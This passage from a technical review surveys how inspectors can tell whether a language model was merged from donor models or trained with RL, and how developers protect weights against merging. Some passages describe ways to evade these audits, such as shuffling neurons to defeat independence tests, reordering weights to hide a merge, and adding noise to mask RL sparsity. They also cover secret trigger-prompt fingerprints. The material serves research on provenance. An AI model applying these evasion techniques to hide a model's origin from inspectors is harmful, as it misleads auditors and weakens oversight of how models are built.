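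Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which adds rounding errors. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original, while one light fine-tune of Llama 2 had 0.9998 with its parent. The rounding errors were about 6% as large as the weights and the changes from fine-tuning only about 2%, so overall similarity can't separate a quantised copy from a lightly fine-tuned one.

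A least-squares fit should work better, because rounding errors unrelated to the donor's vector average out. With half a million sampled weights, those two figures imply a standard error of only about 0.004 in the donor's coefficient. However, *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* found that RL updates were about 250 times smaller than SFT updates. For a vector that small, the standard error would be about 1, making the sample useless, but using all 7 billion weights would reduce it to about 0.01. These are rough estimates, since Bin Adil and Aamir did not decompose a quantised merge.

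### Family trees

Other researchers start with a collection of models and try to work out which came from which. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) does this by comparing the models' weights. A parent and child are usually closer together than more distant relatives. Fine-tuning also usually reduces the number of extreme weight values, so the method treats the model with more of them as the parent. On four collections of 105 image models, it identified 83% to 100% of the links correctly.

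The method gives every model exactly one parent, so it would place a merged model under only one of its donors. In a small separate experiment, Horwitz and colleagues averaged pairs of unrelated image models, fine-tuned the results and identified both parents every time. This was much easier than the usual case because the merged models had cosine similarities of 0.19 to 0.98 with their true parents and about zero with the unrelated model. Donors that share a base would all have similarities close to 1 with the merged model.

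Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, rebuilt family trees without access to the weights. Their method needs queries that return the probability of a given text, plus a list of the tasks used for fine-tuning. Training on a task makes its examples more probable, and later descendants inherit most of that increase. A child should therefore beat its parent on one task and match it on the others. If $\delta_{(1)}$ and $\delta_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest gains of model $m$ over a possible parent $f$, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest, the score is

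$$s(f \to m) = \delta_{(1)} - \max\big(\delta_{(2)}, |\delta_{\min}|\big)$$

Using the actual training examples, the method found the right parent 74% of the time, against about 17% for random guessing. With new examples of the same tasks, accuracy fell to 56%. For the trees grown from an 8-billion-parameter model it fell to 23%, below the 33% achieved by assuming every model came directly from the root. Access to the weights helps a great deal, since a comparison method that used weight distances found every parent-child link, though not which model was the parent.

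Ogawa and colleagues exclude merges. A merge of a maths specialist and a summarisation specialist would outperform the base model at both tasks, so their method would probably misclassify it as a model trained on one task after the other.

### Tests of independence

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used the arbitrary order of a network's neurons to test whether two models started from different random weights. They shuffle one model's neurons $T$ times and count how often a shuffled copy is at least as similar to the second model as the original is. In essence, the p-value is

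$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled copies at least as similar}}{T + 1}$$

A small value means the two models' neurons line up more closely than chance would explain. A faster version matches the neurons directly, without repeated shuffling.

Among 210 pairs of models with the Llama 7B architecture, the tests identified all 69 related pairs, including pairs in which one model had been trained on an additional 750 billion tokens. Comparing the models' outputs was unreliable. Llama 2's predictions were closer to those of Amber, an unrelated model, than to those of Code Llama, which was derived from Llama 2.

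Anyone can defeat the basic test by shuffling the neurons before release. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second version that matches the two models' neurons separately on two sets of signals in each layer. A shuffle has to reorder both sets together, so the two matchings should agree if the models are related. This version has no guaranteed error rate, but its output behaved like a p-value on 141 pairs of unrelated models. It still worked after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

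Both versions test for shared starting weights, which is useful but not specific to merging, because a merged model shares its starting weights with every fine-tuned version of the same base, including its donors. A positive result shows that adding the donor's vector was feasible, but does not show that anyone did it.

Tests of many model fingerprints don't show whether the fingerprint can tell a model's true sources from other related models. *AttnDiff* (2026) and *FNF* (2026) both report recognising the three parents of a merged 7-billion-parameter model from its internal signals. In the AttnDiff comparison, even a plain cosine similarity of the weights scored at least 0.9989 for each parent. But models with a common base usually score above 0.99 anyway, and the comparison for that merge lists only true parents. To show that a fingerprint can identify parents, researchers would also have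 to test models from the same base that were not in the merge. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) likewise measures robustness by how similar a derived model stays to its source.

### Tests that need only queries

An inspector may have access to a model only through its developer's interface. *Stemma* (2026) describes a test for this case that uses 40 multiple-choice questions per source model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers an exact test based on the order in which a developer presented its training data. The order of pretraining data would identify only the base model, but the order of a donor's fine-tuning data might identify the donor. This test requires the developer's records, as well as either a lot of text from the suspect model or retraining several models.

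*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most provenance methods either test one pair of models or choose the single most similar candidate. Choosing one candidate cannot identify all the donors of a merge that has several.

A developer can make a model easier to recognise in later merges by embedding a fingerprint before release, usually a secret prompt that triggers a particular answer. *MergePrint* (2024) trains the fingerprint to survive merging. Because the other donors are unknown before release, the method simulates a merge with the base model, $\theta_{\text{base}} + \alpha(\theta_{\text{owner}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$, and trains until the resulting weakened model gives the secret answer.

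Whether a fingerprint survives a merge depends on its type and the donor's weight. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) embedded 1,024 fingerprints in Llama 3.1 8B and merged it with the base or the Instruct version. More than 60% survived when the fingerprinted model had a weight of at least 0.5, which is plenty because an owner needs only a few to respond. In *DNF* (2026), a method that used natural-sounding prompts as triggers had largely failed by the time the weight dropped to 0.5 under task arithmetic and 0.6 under TIES, while one that used rare tokens survived much better. A donor in a five-way average has a weight of only 0.2, well below the weights at which these results are encouraging.

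Subtraction can also remove a fingerprint. In a skill vector like Tang and colleagues', any fingerprint embedded before RL would be in the models from both before and after RL, so it would mostly cancel out. To protect an agentic skill, the owner has to add the fingerprint during or after the training that produces the skill.

| Test | What the inspector needs | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
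| Least squares | Weights of the merged model, the base and the donors | Each donor's coefficient |
| Family tree from weights | Weights of every model in the collection | The closest relative, assuming one parent |
| Independence test | Weights of both models | Shared starting weights |
| Family tree from probabilities | Queries that return probabilities, and examples of the training tasks | The likely parent, assuming there is only one |
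| Multiple-choice fingerprint | Queries | A probable common origin |
| Data-order test | Queries and the developer's training record | Dependence on that training run |
| Embedded fingerprint | Queries, and an owner who prepared in advance | A contribution from the fingerprinted model |

### Making weights unmergeable

Some developers would rather prevent merging than detect it. One approach scrambles the weights without changing what the model computes. Reordering the neurons is the simplest way, and attention layers allow others. A basic attention layer compares tokens through the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, so for any invertible matrix $M$,

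$$(W_Q M)(W_K M^{-\top})^\top = W_Q M M^{-1} W_K^\top = W_Q W_K^\top$$

Some transformations change a model's weights so that they no longer line up with those of related models, but leave the model working as before. PaRaMS and Merge-Lock both use transformations of this general kind.

The protection may not last. *Model Unmerging* (2025), which introduced Merge-Lock, reports that attacks on PaRaMS could restore up to 95% of the merged model's performance. This is unsurprising when the base model is public, because an attacker can use it to see how the weights were originally arranged. Rinaldi and colleagues designed their neuron-matching methods to help transfer between models, but these methods solve much the same problem.

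A second approach builds the resistance into training. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection*, spread the information a task depends on across more layers, then altered the weights so that merging causes interference. This cut the accuracy of merged models by up to 90%, while the protected model itself lost less than 1.5%. *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* (2026) also works during training, because scrambling methods must rewrite all of a model's weights and so cannot protect a LoRA adapter released alone.

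None of these defences prevents someone from distilling the donor, which transfers its skills without using its weights. They could still be useful on a recipient. A developer could release its model in scrambled form to stop outsiders from adding a public agent vector to it, although ordinary fine-tuning would still work.

A developer could also hide a merge by reordering the neurons afterwards, so that subtracting the base no longer gives a meaningful task vector. Zhu and colleagues' second test should still detect the shared origin, and an inspector could try to match the neurons to the base's before fitting the coefficients. Bin Adil and Aamir also compare singular values, which neither reordering nor rotation changes. If a model's singular values match the base's but its weights look unrelated, it is worth examining further.

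### Do sparse updates reveal RL?

If the donor is unknown, an inspector might at least hope to see that RL contributed to the model. RL often leaves most weights unchanged, but the three agents in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* had changed anywhere from 3% to 54% of theirs. No single threshold fits that range, and some kinds of SFT fall inside it. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* compared several kinds of training:

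| Training | Parameters unchanged |
|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | 91.2% |
| The same, repeated over several rounds | 69.4% |
| SFT on outside data | 6.8% |
| Preference training on unfamiliar data | about 7% |
| Preference training on familiar data | 81.4% |

The paper counts preference training as RL. The deciding factor seems to be how close the training data are to what the model would already write. RL data are close because the model generates them itself, and the same is true of SFT on an agent's own successful attempts.

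Much of the sparsity comes from rounding, so it is also easily lost. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured an RL run in which only 0.54% of the weights in the trainer's 32-bit copy stayed the same after an update, and *The Path Not Taken* found that raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity. A developer could also hide the pattern by adding a tiny amount of noise to every weight.

Merging makes the sparse pattern even harder to see. The overlaps reported for the three agents imply that about 74% of the parameters changed in at least one of them, so a merge of all three would look much denser than the coding agent alone. Adding an RL vector to a recipient with its own SFT hides the pattern almost completely, because the SFT has already changed nearly every weight. An inspector would need the recipient's checkpoint from just before the merge to isolate the sparse RL changes.

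LoRA removes the signal, because its updates are dense whether the training was SFT or RL. The update's low rank may show that someone used LoRA, but not which kind of training they did.

The positions of the changed weights are not much more informative. *The Path Not Taken* compared five RL runs from the same model, with different data and algorithms. In one layer, the sets of changed weights overlapped by about 0.58, compared with roughly 0.43 expected by chance. The pattern depends partly on the starting model, so it is weak evidence of which skill the RL taught.

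Even proof of RL would not show that the model is an agent, since much RL trains mathematical reasoning. Proof that one of its parents was an agent would not show this either, since Chung and colleagues' theorem prover and several of the merges that Li and colleagues tested had lost nearly all of a parent's skill with tools. An inspector who finds a coefficient of 0.5 for an agentic donor knows whose training records to request, but has to run the merged model on long tasks to find out whether the skill survived.
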